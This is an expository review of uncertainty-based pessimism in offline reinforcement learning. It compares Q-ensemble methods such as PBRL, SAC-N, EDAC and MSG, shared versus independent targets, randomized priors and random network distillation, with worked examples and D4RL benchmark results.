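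The bound requires the dataset to cover only the best policy's path, so data can be sparse elsewhere without weakening the guarantee. Earlier theory usually assumed that the dataset covered the whole task reasonably well. The learned policy also doesn't have to resemble the one that produced the data. For example, a dataset full of bad driving is good enough if it also contains an adequate record of the good route.

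If the best policy runs through states that the data don't cover, Γ is large there and the bound is weak. Steier notes that the agent avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value is high. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general. Their proof concerns linear tasks, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. For any algorithm, there is a linear task and a dataset on which the expected shortfall is at least a constant times the uncertainty summed along the best path.

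The guarantee requires Γ to bound the error everywhere. The bound does not change if Γ is too large at an action off the best policy's path, but if Γ is too small at even one action the agent can reach, ι can be negative there, and the policy may choose that action because its estimate is too high. This requirement is harder to meet than that for an ordinary error bar, because V̂ comes from the same data as the estimate of its update.

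A penalty that is guaranteed to be large enough can easily be much larger than necessary. For tasks with a finite list of states, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two penalties. The first is about H/√n, where H is the number of steps in the task and n is the visit count. The second replaces H with the standard deviation of the reward plus the next state's value. In a 100-step task where that standard deviation is 10, the second penalty is ten times smaller. Randomness in the environment rightly increases the second penalty, because noisier outcomes take more samples to average out, but the penalty still goes to zero as data accumulate.

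### Why disagreement can serve as the penalty

Nobody can compute Γ exactly for a neural network. The argument that disagreement can replace it starts with a model simple enough to solve by hand, in which each member's estimate is a weighted sum of two features:

Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

For a wheeled robot, x₁ might be its speed and x₂ the steepness of the ground. Each member starts with random weights, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The dataset contains one example, from a drive at speed 1 on flat ground, with features (1, 0) and a value of y.

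1. A member's estimate for this example is w₁, so its error is w₁ − y.
2. Training moves w₁ until it equals y. It leaves w₂ where it started, because x₂ is 0 in the only example and w₂ has no effect on the error.
3. After training, the member's estimate at any other point is y·x₁ + w₂·x₂.

The first term is the same for every member, so the variance across the ensemble is x₂² and the standard deviation is the absolute value of x₂. The members agree on flat ground, but their standard deviation is 1 at a steepness of 1 and 3 at a steepness of 3. More driving on flat ground would not change this, because that data leaves each member's random starting weight for steepness unchanged.

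The disagreement at (100, 0) is zero, although the robot has never gone faster than 1. If the value really is proportional to speed, one example is enough to determine it, and a penalty would be a mistake. But if the robot tips over at high speed, every member is wrong by the same amount, and the agent receives no penalty. Disagreement shows what the data leave undecided among the functions that the members can represent, but it can't show that the true function is not one of them.

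The zero at (100, 0) also depends on every member fitting the same value exactly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the linear case with noise of variance 1 in the recorded values. They start from a normal distribution over possible weights and update it with the data. If the weights have a variance of 1 beforehand and the dataset contains n copies of the example, their formula puts the variance of the estimate at

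x₁²/(n + 1) + x₂²

With one example, the standard deviation at (100, 0) is about 71, because any error in w₁ is multiplied by 100. With 10,000 examples, it is about 1. The second term does not shrink as examples are added. If every member of an ensemble fits the same noisy value exactly, the ensemble reproduces the second term but misses the first.

With any number of features, the variance is

xᵀ Λ⁻¹ x, where Λ = I + the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the recorded examples

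Jin and colleagues prove that, in linear tasks, the square root of this expression satisfies their condition on Γ when multiplied by a large enough factor β. Bai and colleagues point out that an ensemble's standard deviation estimates the same square root. Disagreement among Q-networks therefore has the right form for the theorem's penalty, at least when values are linear in known features.

The link to visit counts follows from giving each pair of state and action its own feature. The standard deviation then becomes

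1/√(N + 1)

where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data. It is 1 for a pair that the data never contain, 0.5 after 3 visits and 0.1 after 99. When pairs share features, the formula also gives sensible answers in continuous spaces, where plain counts fail.

Deep Q-networks depart from this analysis in several ways. They learn their features during training, so the directions that the data cover keep changing. Jin and colleagues' β grows with the number of features times the number of steps. With 10 features and 100 steps, it is more than a thousand times an unspecified constant, while penalty weights used in practice are usually single digits or less. In the linear analysis, every member is also fitted to the same fixed targets, but Bai and colleagues' own algorithm gives each member a target based on that member's estimates. The theory supports disagreement as a sensible form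 for the penalty, but experiments have to test whether it is adequate in neural networks.

### Ten networks and a direct push on new actions

Bai and colleagues' algorithm, PBRL, trains ten Q-networks and subtracts 0.01 times the standard deviation of their estimates from the Bellman target. In their tests, this penalty alone did not control the values of actions missing from the dataset.

PBRL therefore also trains the networks on actions missing from the data. For each recorded state, it samples ten actions from the current policy and trains each network toward its own estimate of each action's value, minus a multiple of the networks' disagreement about that action. The multiple starts at 5, when the estimates are poor, and falls to 0.2. The networks nearly agree on actions close to the data, so those actions keep most of their value, while the penalty is larger for actions far from the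 data.

PBRL performed badly without the sampled actions, and sampling just two per state improved it. Bai and colleagues tried several other ways to control the networks' output away from the data, including a penalty on large weights, a limit on how steeply the output can change, and low starting values, but none worked. Training the values of sampled actions toward zero also failed because the networks are smooth, so the values of recorded actions fell too.

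On 15 D4RL datasets, PBRL averaged 74.4 points, against 67.6 for TD3+BC and 53.3 for MOPO. Adding a fixed random network to each Q-network raised PBRL's average to 76.7. Bai and colleagues also measured disagreement in recorded states during training on a walking task. It was lowest for recorded actions, slightly higher for recorded actions with a little random noise, and much higher for heavily altered or random actions. The argument requires this ordering, but PBRL had already trained these networks on unrecorded actions.

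### Hundreds of networks and no sampling

SAC-N, which uses the lowest of N estimates, does not use sampled actions. All its Q-networks share one target, a choice that later critics of the method dispute. It differs from ordinary soft actor-critic only in the number of Q-networks, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the larger ensemble.

An and colleagues mainly compared their method with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions outside the data without using an ensemble. The table gives D4RL scores from their own runs. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert.

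| Dataset | Soft actor-critic, 2 networks | CQL | SAC-N | Networks in SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 10 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 500 |
| Walker2d, medium | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.0 | 10 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 100 |
| Average of 18 datasets | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | |

SAC-N scores far higher than an agent with two Q-networks on most datasets. One exception is the HalfCheetah data recorded over an expert's entire training, where two networks scored 86.8 and SAC-N 84.5. This fits the theory, because those data cover both good and bad behaviour and so leave the agent little need for extra pessimism. SAC-N's largest gains over CQL come from mediocre or mixed data, and the two methods are close on expert data.

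Extra networks did not help CQL. Its score on the medium Hopper data fell from 61.9 with two networks to 43.7 with a hundred, so a larger ensemble does not improve every algorithm.

An and colleagues also tested whether the penalty is larger for unfamiliar actions. With ten networks and the medium HalfCheetah data, they measured the gap between the mean and the lowest estimate in recorded states, for both actions from the policy that produced the data and random actions. The gap was much larger for random actions throughout training, and this difference grew as they added networks. This is good evidence about unfamiliar actions, although random ones are an easy case because they usually lie far from anything in the data. The experiment doesn't directly test unfamiliar states.

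SAC-N succeeds on HalfCheetah with ten networks and no sampled actions, while PBRL fails without them. PBRL may need sampled actions partly because its other penalty, the one in the target, is weak. That penalty subtracts only 0.01 standard deviations, whereas taking the lowest of ten estimates, as SAC-N does, subtracts about 1.56, some 150 times as much.

The results on Hopper are harder to explain. SAC-N needed between 200 and 500 networks. On the medium data, it scored 7.3 with 50 networks and 100.3 with 500. By the formula for the expected minimum, this tenfold increase raises the implied penalty weight only from about 2.25 to 3.03. Either the result is extremely sensitive to the weight, or the extra networks contribute something besides a larger deduction, such as disagreement in directions where 50 networks happen to agree. An and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, and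 their variant, EDAC, adds a training term that keeps the networks different.

Training five hundred networks is faster than it sounds, because each is small and a graphics processor runs them in parallel. A thousand training updates took 44 seconds, compared with 21 for two networks and 38 for CQL. Memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes.

The method did worse on one dataset of 25 human demonstrations (5,000 transitions), in which a simulated robotic hand turns a pen. SAC-N with a hundred networks scored 9.5, compared with 35.2 for CQL and 25.8 for simply imitating the demonstrations. An and colleagues suggest that the dataset's small size may be part of the reason. When they mixed the demonstrations with data from a policy trained to imitate them, SAC-N scored 64.1 and CQL 27.2.

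### Larger batches in place of more networks

A year later, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, found that SAC-N could work with far fewer networks. They kept the algorithm but trained it on batches of 10,000 transitions instead of 256, and multiplied the learning rate by 6.25, the square root of the ratio of the batch sizes. The largest ensemble needed for any dataset fell from 500 networks to 50. The average score over nine datasets was 93.4, compared with 92.6 for the original SAC-N, and the score on the medium Hopper data was 100.7.

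Training time fell to between a third and a quarter on average. Memory use did not fall, because the large batches used the memory the smaller ensemble had freed.

Nikulin and colleagues traced the effect to how fast disagreement develops. During training, the standard deviation across the networks levels off at recorded actions but keeps growing for a very long time at random ones. Larger batches make the ratio of the second to the first rise sooner. To test this, they trained equal-sized ensembles with small and large batches on two datasets. They let the small-batch version run for 10 million updates instead of 1 million, and it reached the same ratio, but much later.

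This makes ensembles more practical, since a designer can trade the number of networks against batch size or training time. It also shows a gap between the method and the linear theory, where the uncertainty at an action depends only on the data and the prior assumptions. The uncertainty in a deep Q-ensemble also depends on how long it has been trained, so the same dataset can produce a mild or severe penalty for the same unrecorded action.

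### Confident predictions on new actions

The experiments give some support to letting agents take new actions whose values are well determined. An and colleagues measured the distance between each trained policy's actions and the recorded ones on the medium datasets. SAC-N chose from a wider range of actions than CQL and earned higher returns. On the medium Hopper data, imitation scores 54.1 and SAC-N scores 100.3, so SAC-N must have found something better than the recorded behaviour. Bai and colleagues make the same argument about actions just outside the data. A method that treats all unrecorded actions alike tends to avoid these actions, while a disagreement penalty is small for them, so the agent can take them if their estimated value is high.

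The argument is strongest when the recorded behaviour is poor, because staying close to it then loses the most reward. It is weaker when the networks agree on a wrong value. Suppose the road in the van example has a speed camera set to 35. Trips at 30 provide no data about the camera, and trips at 50 show only that fast driving brings fines. The networks may then all estimate the value of driving at 40 as halfway between the values at 30 and 50, with little disagreement and a large shared error. The theorem requires a penalty at least as large as the error, but disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between networks.

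## The case that ensemble members must be trained to stay different

A disagreement penalty responds only to errors on which the members differ, and ordinary training does little to make them differ. They learn from the same data, and in many algorithms they also train toward the same Bellman target. Some researchers therefore think that adding more networks is the wrong remedy, or at least a compute-intensive one, and that the training procedure has to keep the members different.

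In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) attribute the problem to training every ensemble member on the same pessimistic target, a practice they identify in SAC-N and several other algorithms. They argue that each member should learn from its own estimates instead.

### Shared and independent targets

To build a shared target, the algorithm combines the members' estimates of the next state and action into one low number, either their LCB or, as in SAC-N, their minimum, and trains every member toward the resulting target. With independent targets, member i uses only its own estimate:

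yᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′)

These targets contain no penalty. The algorithm subtracts λσ only afterwards, when it uses the members' estimates to improve the policy.

In the earlier example of a path with one uncertain reward, independent targets carry disagreement back along the path, while a shared target removes it from the well-covered steps before that reward. If the members disagree about what lies behind a door at the end of a long corridor, a shared target still makes the agent cautious at the start of the corridor, but uncertainty about the door no longer makes the members' estimates differ there.

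### How a shared penalty can become a bonus

Ghasemipour and colleagues compare the two schemes in infinitely wide neural networks, which are easier to analyse because training changes their outputs as it would those of a linear model with fixed features. The policy is fixed, λ is 1, and in every round the algorithm computes new targets and fits all members to them exactly. Call the next state, together with the action that the policy takes there, the "next pair" of a transition. The result then needs three quantities:

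- R is the list of recorded rewards.
- C is a table of weights. Each entry gives the change in the prediction at one next pair when the target of one recorded transition rises by a point.
- e is what remains of a member's random starting weights in its predictions at the next pairs. It differs between members and averages zero.

A member that has fitted the targets y predicts C·y + e at the next pairs. The next round's targets contain these predictions, so every further round multiplies them by γC. After many rounds, the effects add up to

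B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

This is the backup, the process that carries values from later steps to earlier ones. The theorem gives the lower confidence bound at the next pairs, leaving out a remainder that shrinks to zero:

independent targets: B·C·R − √(average over members of (B·e)²)

shared targets: B·C·R − B·√(average over members of e²)

The squares and roots apply to each entry separately. Both formulas start from B·C·R, the value estimate without pessimism. With independent targets, the algorithm passes each member's own e through the backup and measures the spread at the end. With a shared target, it measures the spread in each round and then passes the deduction through the backup.

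The order matters because C, and therefore B, can contain negative numbers. For example, if a member fits a straight line through the values recorded at speeds of 1 and 2, its prediction at speed 0 is twice the first value minus the second. A more pessimistic value at speed 2 therefore produces a more optimistic prediction at speed 0.

Suppose the members' leftovers have a standard deviation of 1 at transition A's next pair and 3 at transition B's next pair. Suppose also that each point added to the value of B's next pair lowers the prediction at A's next pair by half a point, and that these values don't affect each other in any other way.

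With a shared target, the algorithm deducts 3 from the value of B's next pair, which raises the prediction at A's next pair by 1.5. Subtracting A's own standard deviation of 1 still leaves the value 0.5 higher than with no pessimism. With independent targets, each member's deviation at A's next pair is its own leftover there minus half its leftover at B's. If the two leftovers are uncorrelated, the algorithm subtracts a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.80. A standard deviation is never negative, so independent targets cannot produce a bonus.

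When B contains no negative numbers, the shared scheme instead penalises too heavily. Its deductions add up in full, while the independent members' random deviations partly cancel, so the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one and often much larger.

Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear models to check that the bonus can occur outside infinitely wide networks. Each state and each action was a list of 30 random numbers, rewards were random, and each dataset held five episodes of five steps. The policy under evaluation always repeated the previous recorded action, and γ was 0.5. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and discarded the runs in which the backup would diverge. In 221 runs, the shared penalty turned into a bonus for at least one next state-action pair.

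A run counted even if only one of its 25 next pairs received a bonus, and random rewards on unrelated states don't resemble any practical task. The simulation therefore confirms that the reversal is easy to produce, but it doesn't show how often it happens in real training, where networks are finite, each round makes only one small adjustment, and the policy keeps changing.

### Independent targets in mazes

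Ghasemipour and colleagues propose Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), which trains separate Q-networks on independent targets and adjusts the policy to maximise the LCB. They set λ to 4 or 8. MSG can also include a term from CQL, with weight α, that lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded actions.

Their most demanding tests use the D4RL antmaze tasks. A simulated four-legged robot must walk from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner, but the recorded episodes follow arbitrary paths, so the agent has to join pieces of different episodes into a route. It receives a reward only near the goal.

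| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

MSG's advantage and the benefit of extra members are both greatest in the large mazes. The scores for CQL and IQL come from earlier publications, and Ghasemipour and colleagues could not reproduce CQL's. They also picked the best of eight settings for each ensemble size. On the large "play" dataset, the 64-member version used a λ of 8 without the CQL term, while the 4-member version used a λ of 4 with it, so the gap between 46.8 and 72.6 does not come from the number of networks alone. Still, across all the settings they tried with 1,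 4, 16 and 64 members, larger ensembles generally did better in the large mazes, and small ones depended more on the choice of λ and α.

To test the effect of independence, the researchers changed two lines of code so that all members shared one target, either the ensemble's mean minus its deviation or its minimum. Both versions failed completely on the medium and large mazes, with 4 members and with 64. The researchers ran these variants only twice per setting, compared with five times for MSG, but complete failure at both ensemble sizes is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence that independent targets matter in practice.

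Making the ensemble members independent did not remove the need for other safeguards. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the CQL term can be necessary when the data contain only expert behaviour, because the members then have no examples of poor actions from which to learn their value. The term also helped with the hopping and walking robots, which can fall after a small departure from the data.

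### Why the shared minimum worked for SAC-N

SAC-N trains toward a shared minimum and still did well on locomotion tasks, so a shared target can work. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that the penalty can change sign for some combinations of task, data and policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues consider the scheme unsound because the sign can change at all, but a designer may care more about how often it does.

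Their locomotion results for the shared minimum are mixed. With four members, it is level with MSG in the main text, but in the appendix it is far below MSG and level with using no ensemble. With 64 members, its performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed the same.

The drop may have a simpler cause than a change of sign. By the formula for the expected minimum, increasing the ensemble from 4 members to 64 raises the implied penalty weight from about 1.06 to 2.35. In MSG, λ is set separately, so adding members improves the estimate of the spread without making the agent more pessimistic. An and colleagues chose the size of SAC-N's ensemble separately for each dataset, and a fixed ensemble of 64 is likely to be too pessimistic for some tasks and not pessimistic enough for others.

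That explanation doesn't cover the mazes, where shared targets failed at both sizes. The length of the task may matter. In a maze, the value of the goal must travel back through a long chain of targets, and shared targets deduct a penalty at every link. A running robot earns rewards at every step, and Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the locomotion datasets as close to imitation data, in which a good policy need not stray far from the data. Errors in how the penalty accumulates would then matter less, though the experiments described here don't test this directly.

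### Directions in which every member agrees

An ensemble that disagrees widely about most new actions can still agree about some of them. An and colleagues investigated why SAC-N needed hundreds of networks on the hopping tasks and found that it performed worse when its members' gradients pointed in similar directions. A member's gradient lists how fast its estimate changes as each component of the action increases, so for a car whose action consists of steering and throttle, the gradient has two entries.

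The connection between gradients and the penalty follows in three steps:

1. At a recorded action a, training pulls the members toward the same value, so assume that they agree there exactly.
2. A small move of length k in the direction w changes member j's estimate by about k·(w·gⱼ), where gⱼ is that member's gradient.
3. The value at a is the same for every member, so only the change contributes to the variance.

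This gives

variance of Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ k² · wᵀVw

where V is the covariance matrix of the members' gradients. The disagreement about a nearby action therefore depends on the direction in which it lies. If V has almost no variance in some direction, the agent can move that way with almost no penalty.

Suppose the estimates of four members have the gradients (0.98, 0.20), (0.98, −0.20), (0.98, 0.20) and (0.98, −0.20) with respect to steering and throttle. Increasing the throttle by k spreads the estimates out to a standard deviation of 0.20k. Increasing the steering by k raises every estimate by 0.98k and leaves the standard deviation at zero. The disagreement penalty therefore does nothing to limit steering, and a policy trained on this ensemble will turn the wheel well beyond anything in the data.

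An and colleagues turn this into a bound for gradients of length 1. Let 1 − ε be the lowest cosine similarity between any two members' gradients, so that ε is close to zero when they all point nearly the same way. The variances along the d dimensions of the action add up to 1 minus the squared length of the average gradient, and this sum is at most ε(N − 1)/N. At least one direction must have no more than an equal share of it:

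lowest variance ≤ k² · ε · (N − 1)/(N · d)

In the car example, ε is about 0.08, so some direction has a variance of at most 0.03k².

Their algorithm, Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), adds a term to SAC-N's training loss that pushes the gradients apart at recorded actions:

η/(N − 1) · sum over all pairs i ≠ j of gᵢ·gⱼ

η sets how strongly the term pushes the gradients apart. With η at zero, EDAC is the same as SAC-N. If the four gradients in the example became (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the standard deviation would be about 0.71k in every direction. The term takes little compute because the algorithm can calculate it from the sum of the gradients without comparing each pair.

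The term raises the total variance across all directions. Raising the variance in the weakest direction would be ideal, but optimising that takes a lot of computation, and An and colleagues argue that the two aims are closely related. Even so, a high total can leave one direction with no variance. For example, two gradients of (1, 0) and two of (−1, 0) reach the highest possible total, but there is no disagreement about the throttle because the second component is always zero.

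On the hopping tasks, where SAC-N needed between 200 and 500 networks, EDAC needed fewer than 50. Over the 18 locomotion datasets, EDAC averaged 85.2 points against SAC-N's 84.5, so its benefit is in training time and memory rather than score. It trained in about 30% less time than SAC-N with 500 networks and used about a third of the memory.

The improvement was much larger on the 25 human demonstrations of pen-turning, where SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC scored 52.1, about twice the score from imitating the demonstrations. One would expect a safeguard against accidental agreement to help most on small datasets. But on the random-policy data for hopping and walking, EDAC's averages were five or six points below SAC-N's, with wide variation between runs.

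The diversity term also changes what disagreement means. Members of a plain ensemble disagree because the data don't determine a value, whereas in EDAC they disagree partly because the loss rewards them for it. The term is equally strong in every recorded state, regardless of how much the data show about neighbouring actions. Training on recorded neighbours counteracts it, so the members should still agree where the data are dense. Elsewhere, the penalty comes to depend on distance from the recorded action and on the designer's choice of η. The penalty is then a more reliable barrier but less informative about which new actions have predictable values, and the case for penalising uncertainty instead of novelty relied on that information.

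Larger batches can also reduce the number of networks needed. Nikulin and colleagues later used them to cut the largest SAC-N ensemble to 50 networks without a diversity term. EDAC keeps SAC-N's shared minimum, so it does not answer the objection to shared targets. Its diversity term preserves disagreement about actions close to the recorded ones, not the disagreement about later outcomes that independent targets preserve.

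### Differences that training cannot erase

Another way to keep members apart is to build a fixed difference into each one. An and colleagues credit the idea to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer published in 2018, and describe it as an ensemble version of the prior in Bayesian statistics, the belief that someone holds before seeing any data. Every member is the sum of two networks:

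Qᵢ(s, a) = fᵢ(s, a) + pᵢ(s, a)

Training adjusts fᵢ. The prior pᵢ keeps its random starting weights for good.

Where data are plentiful, fᵢ learns to output the target minus the prior pᵢ, so the members' sums fᵢ + pᵢ agree. Where there are no data, fᵢ is not trained to cancel pᵢ, and the sums differ because the priors do.

In the earlier linear example of a wheeled robot, the members disagreed about slopes only because training never changed their random starting weights for steepness, w₂. Weight decay, which many training procedures include, removes that disagreement. It shrinks every trainable weight a little at each update. Without data on slopes to counteract this, w₂ drifts to zero in every member, and they all come to predict that steepness has no effect. If each member also has a fixed prior weight p₂, weight decay still shrinks w₂ to zero but leaves p₂ unchanged, so the members continue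 to disagree.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026) explain in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that when an algorithm trains a whole distribution of Q-values toward one shared target, the distribution can solve the training problem perfectly by shrinking to a single point. They list early stopping, a constraint that keeps the distribution spread out, and priors as ways to prevent this.

The designer must choose the scale of the priors. A small prior produces little disagreement away from the data, and a large one is harder for fᵢ to cancel where the data are good. Priors improved PBRL's score by only about two points, but that algorithm already trained its networks on unrecorded actions.

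### What full ensembles cost, and where cheaper ones failed

Keeping the members entirely separate multiplies computation and memory by the number of members. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that use less of each and had worked in ordinary prediction tasks. A multi-head ensemble shares one network except for the last layer, as bootstrapped DQN did. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network processes several copies of the input together and produces one estimate for each. A batch ensemble shares the main weights, and each member rescales them with small vectors of its own. The table shows training speed relative to a single network.

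| Design | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Training 64 separate networks was about nine times slower than training one. On a newer graphics processor and with different code, SAC-N took only about twice as long with 500 networks as with two, so the added training time for small networks depends heavily on how well they run in parallel. Heavy computing demands are harder to avoid with large networks. On a second benchmark, where rival methods used networks about 60 times as big, Ghasemipour and colleagues kept their small ones because a large ensemble of big networks would have needed many devices. MSG matched or beat its rivals on every task except making a simulated humanoid run, which appeared to require the bigger networks.

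On locomotion tasks with four members, the three more efficient designs were competitive, and batch ensembles did best among them. In the mazes, all three failed for most settings, with either 4 or 64 members. This is probably because members that share weights also share errors, although the experiments do not establish the cause. Success on the locomotion datasets is weak evidence that a design can replace a full ensemble, because going from 4 separate networks to 64 made no noticeable difference on them.

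This bears on Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who describe their network as equal to an ensemble in measuring uncertainty at nearly the cost of a single network. Each layer has one shared weight matrix W, and member k multiplies it, entry by entry, by a simple matrix built from two vectors:

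Wₖ = W ∘ (vₖsₖᵀ)

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each member adds 512. Twenty members therefore make the layer 16% larger, whereas twenty separate networks would need twenty times the weights. Each member's vectors start as random patterns of plus and minus signs, so the members differ from the start without a diversity term.

Nguyen and colleagues combined this network with a shared minimum and a term that favours recorded actions, and averaged 83.6 points on 15 locomotion datasets. A thousand updates took 17.8 seconds, compared with 32.4 for CQL and 103 for PBRL, and memory use was just under a gigabyte. The method is fast partly because it updates the policy half as often as the Q-networks.

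They compare their score with 71.2 for "EDAC-10", which appears to be EDAC limited to ten networks. EDAC averages 82.9 on the same 15 datasets with the ensemble sizes that An and colleagues chose. A fairer conclusion is that the rank-one network matches EDAC on locomotion while using fewer computational resources.

The claim that it measures uncertainty as well as separate networks do is doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of members on one walking dataset:

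| Members | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.19 | 92.9 | 112.8 | 23 | 0.4 |
| Average Q-value | 300 billion | 410 | 373 | −5 million | −2 trillion |

The values exploded upward with two members and downward with 15 or more. The implied penalty weight rises only from about 1.56 with 10 members to 1.75 with 15. SAC-N used 100 separate networks on expert walking data without this collapse, so the rank-one members do not seem to behave like separate networks under a shared minimum. The design is essentially the batch ensemble that Ghasemipour and colleagues had tested, and Nguyen and colleagues evaluated it on the kind of task where batch ensembles had already worked.

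Chenreddy and Delage change how the target uses disagreement. SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, so its target can combine estimates from different members. Suppose one member assigns two actions values of 10 and 0, another assigns them 0 and 10, and the policy picks each action half the time. The average is 5 for each member, but SAC-N takes the minimum for each action, which gives 0.

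Chenreddy and Delage replace these separate minimums with a set of plausible combinations of values. Their best-performing version fits an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the members, and the lowest average value within it is

mean − Υ · √(πᵀΣπ)

where π lists the policy's probability of taking each action, Σ records how the members' estimates vary together, and Υ is the size of the ellipsoid. The square root is the standard deviation of the policy's average value across the members. The formula is therefore a lower confidence bound for the whole policy in that state, and errors that offset each other no longer count twice.

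They also replace the ensemble with an epistemic neural network, or Epinet, which is one main network with a small addition that takes a random vector as an extra input. Each vector produces a slightly different Q-function. Part of the addition is a fixed random prior. During training, each function is trained towards the shared target plus its own random noise. The added noise keeps the functions from collapsing into one and makes them disagree about noisy data, unlike the members in the linear example.

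The scores below are averages over data from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking behaviour, with 100 as the level of the neutral policy.

| Task | Recorded transitions | SAC-N | Ellipsoid over an ensemble | Ellipsoid from an Epinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 77 |
| CartPole | 10,000 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| CartPole | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 97 |
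| LunarLander | 10,000 | 93 | 101 | 102 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 106 |

The largest gain came on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, when only 1,000 transitions were available. With more data, the methods' scores converged. In RiverSwim, a small task with a finite list of states, the score rose from 47 to 60 with ten transitions per state, and all methods came close to 100 with a thousand. On another such task, SAC-N was slightly ahead at the middle dataset size. The Epinet version ranked among the top three methods in each of five Atari games.

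These results support structured uncertainty and low-compute random priors where data are scarce and the agent chooses from a short list of actions. The experiments did not test independent targets, since every version computes one pessimistic value for the next state. They also did not include the long mazes with continuous actions where Ghasemipour and colleagues found that lower-compute ensembles and shared targets failed.

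## The case for measuring novelty directly or staying close to the data

Disagreement among Q-networks is an indirect sign that an action is absent from the data, because it also depends on rewards, Bellman targets and the length of training. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure novelty directly. Others keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour without measuring novelty at all.

Training time is another reason to look for alternatives. In SAC-N's original code, going from two networks to 500 only doubled the training time, probably because the code was so slow for other reasons that the extra networks added little. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, timed SAC-N in a faster software framework, where a million updates took 13 minutes with two networks and 424 minutes with 500. They consider it infeasible to train even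 ten Q-networks efficiently if each has 80 million parameters.

### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty with just two networks. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced it as a bonus for exploring agents. The target network T has random weights that never change. A second network, the predictor P, learns to reproduce T's outputs on the training data. The novelty of an input x is the error that remains:

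b(x) = ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' outputs. It should be small for inputs like those in the training data and large for others. In offline learning, each input is usually a state together with an action.

In the linear example of the wheeled robot, with features for speed and steepness (x₂), suppose P and T are both weighted sums of the two features, with independent random starting weights of variance 1, and the data contain only driving on flat ground. Training makes P's weight for speed equal to T's but leaves its weight for steepness unchanged. The remaining squared error averages 2x₂², which is proportional to the variance of a Q-ensemble, x₂². But RND needs no rewards, and randomness in the environment adds nothing to the error because T always gives the same output for the same input.

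P's starting weight for steepness might happen to be close to T's, and slopes would then look familiar. Giving the networks many outputs makes this less likely, and Nikulin and colleagues use 32.

Like the Q-ensemble, RND does not flag unprecedented speeds on flat ground, because its error is small wherever the predictor generalises correctly. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* acknowledges that, in the extreme case, a powerful enough optimiser could find a predictor that copies the target on every input. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading of the novelty signal as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, along with its dependence on how the random network is initialised.

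### Turning the bonus into a penalty

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed that an offline agent subtract the bonus that an exploring agent would add. They first settled where to subtract it. An offline algorithm without a dynamics model trains only on recorded transitions, and a well-trained novelty measure is close to zero on all of them, so subtracting it from the recorded rewards changes almost nothing. The penalty has to go on the next action, which the policy chooses and the data may lack:

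y = r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

With exact values for every state and action, subtracting the penalty b from the reward would produce the same policy as subtracting it from the next state-action value in the target. The first version gives Q = r − b + γQ(s′, a′). Adding b to both sides and writing Q⁺ for Q + b gives the second, Q⁺ = r + γ[Q⁺(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]. In both versions, the policy maximises the discounted sum of r − b. Because b concerns a single step, subtracting it in every target does not count the same uncertainty repeatedly, as a penalty on Q-disagreement can.

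RND performed poorly as b in Rezaeifar and colleagues' experiments, although it was the obvious choice. On data from a simulated walking robot, its error was about the same for recorded actions, recorded actions with added noise and random actions. They suggested that RND works better on images than on joint angles and torques, because random networks are known to extract meaningful features from images.

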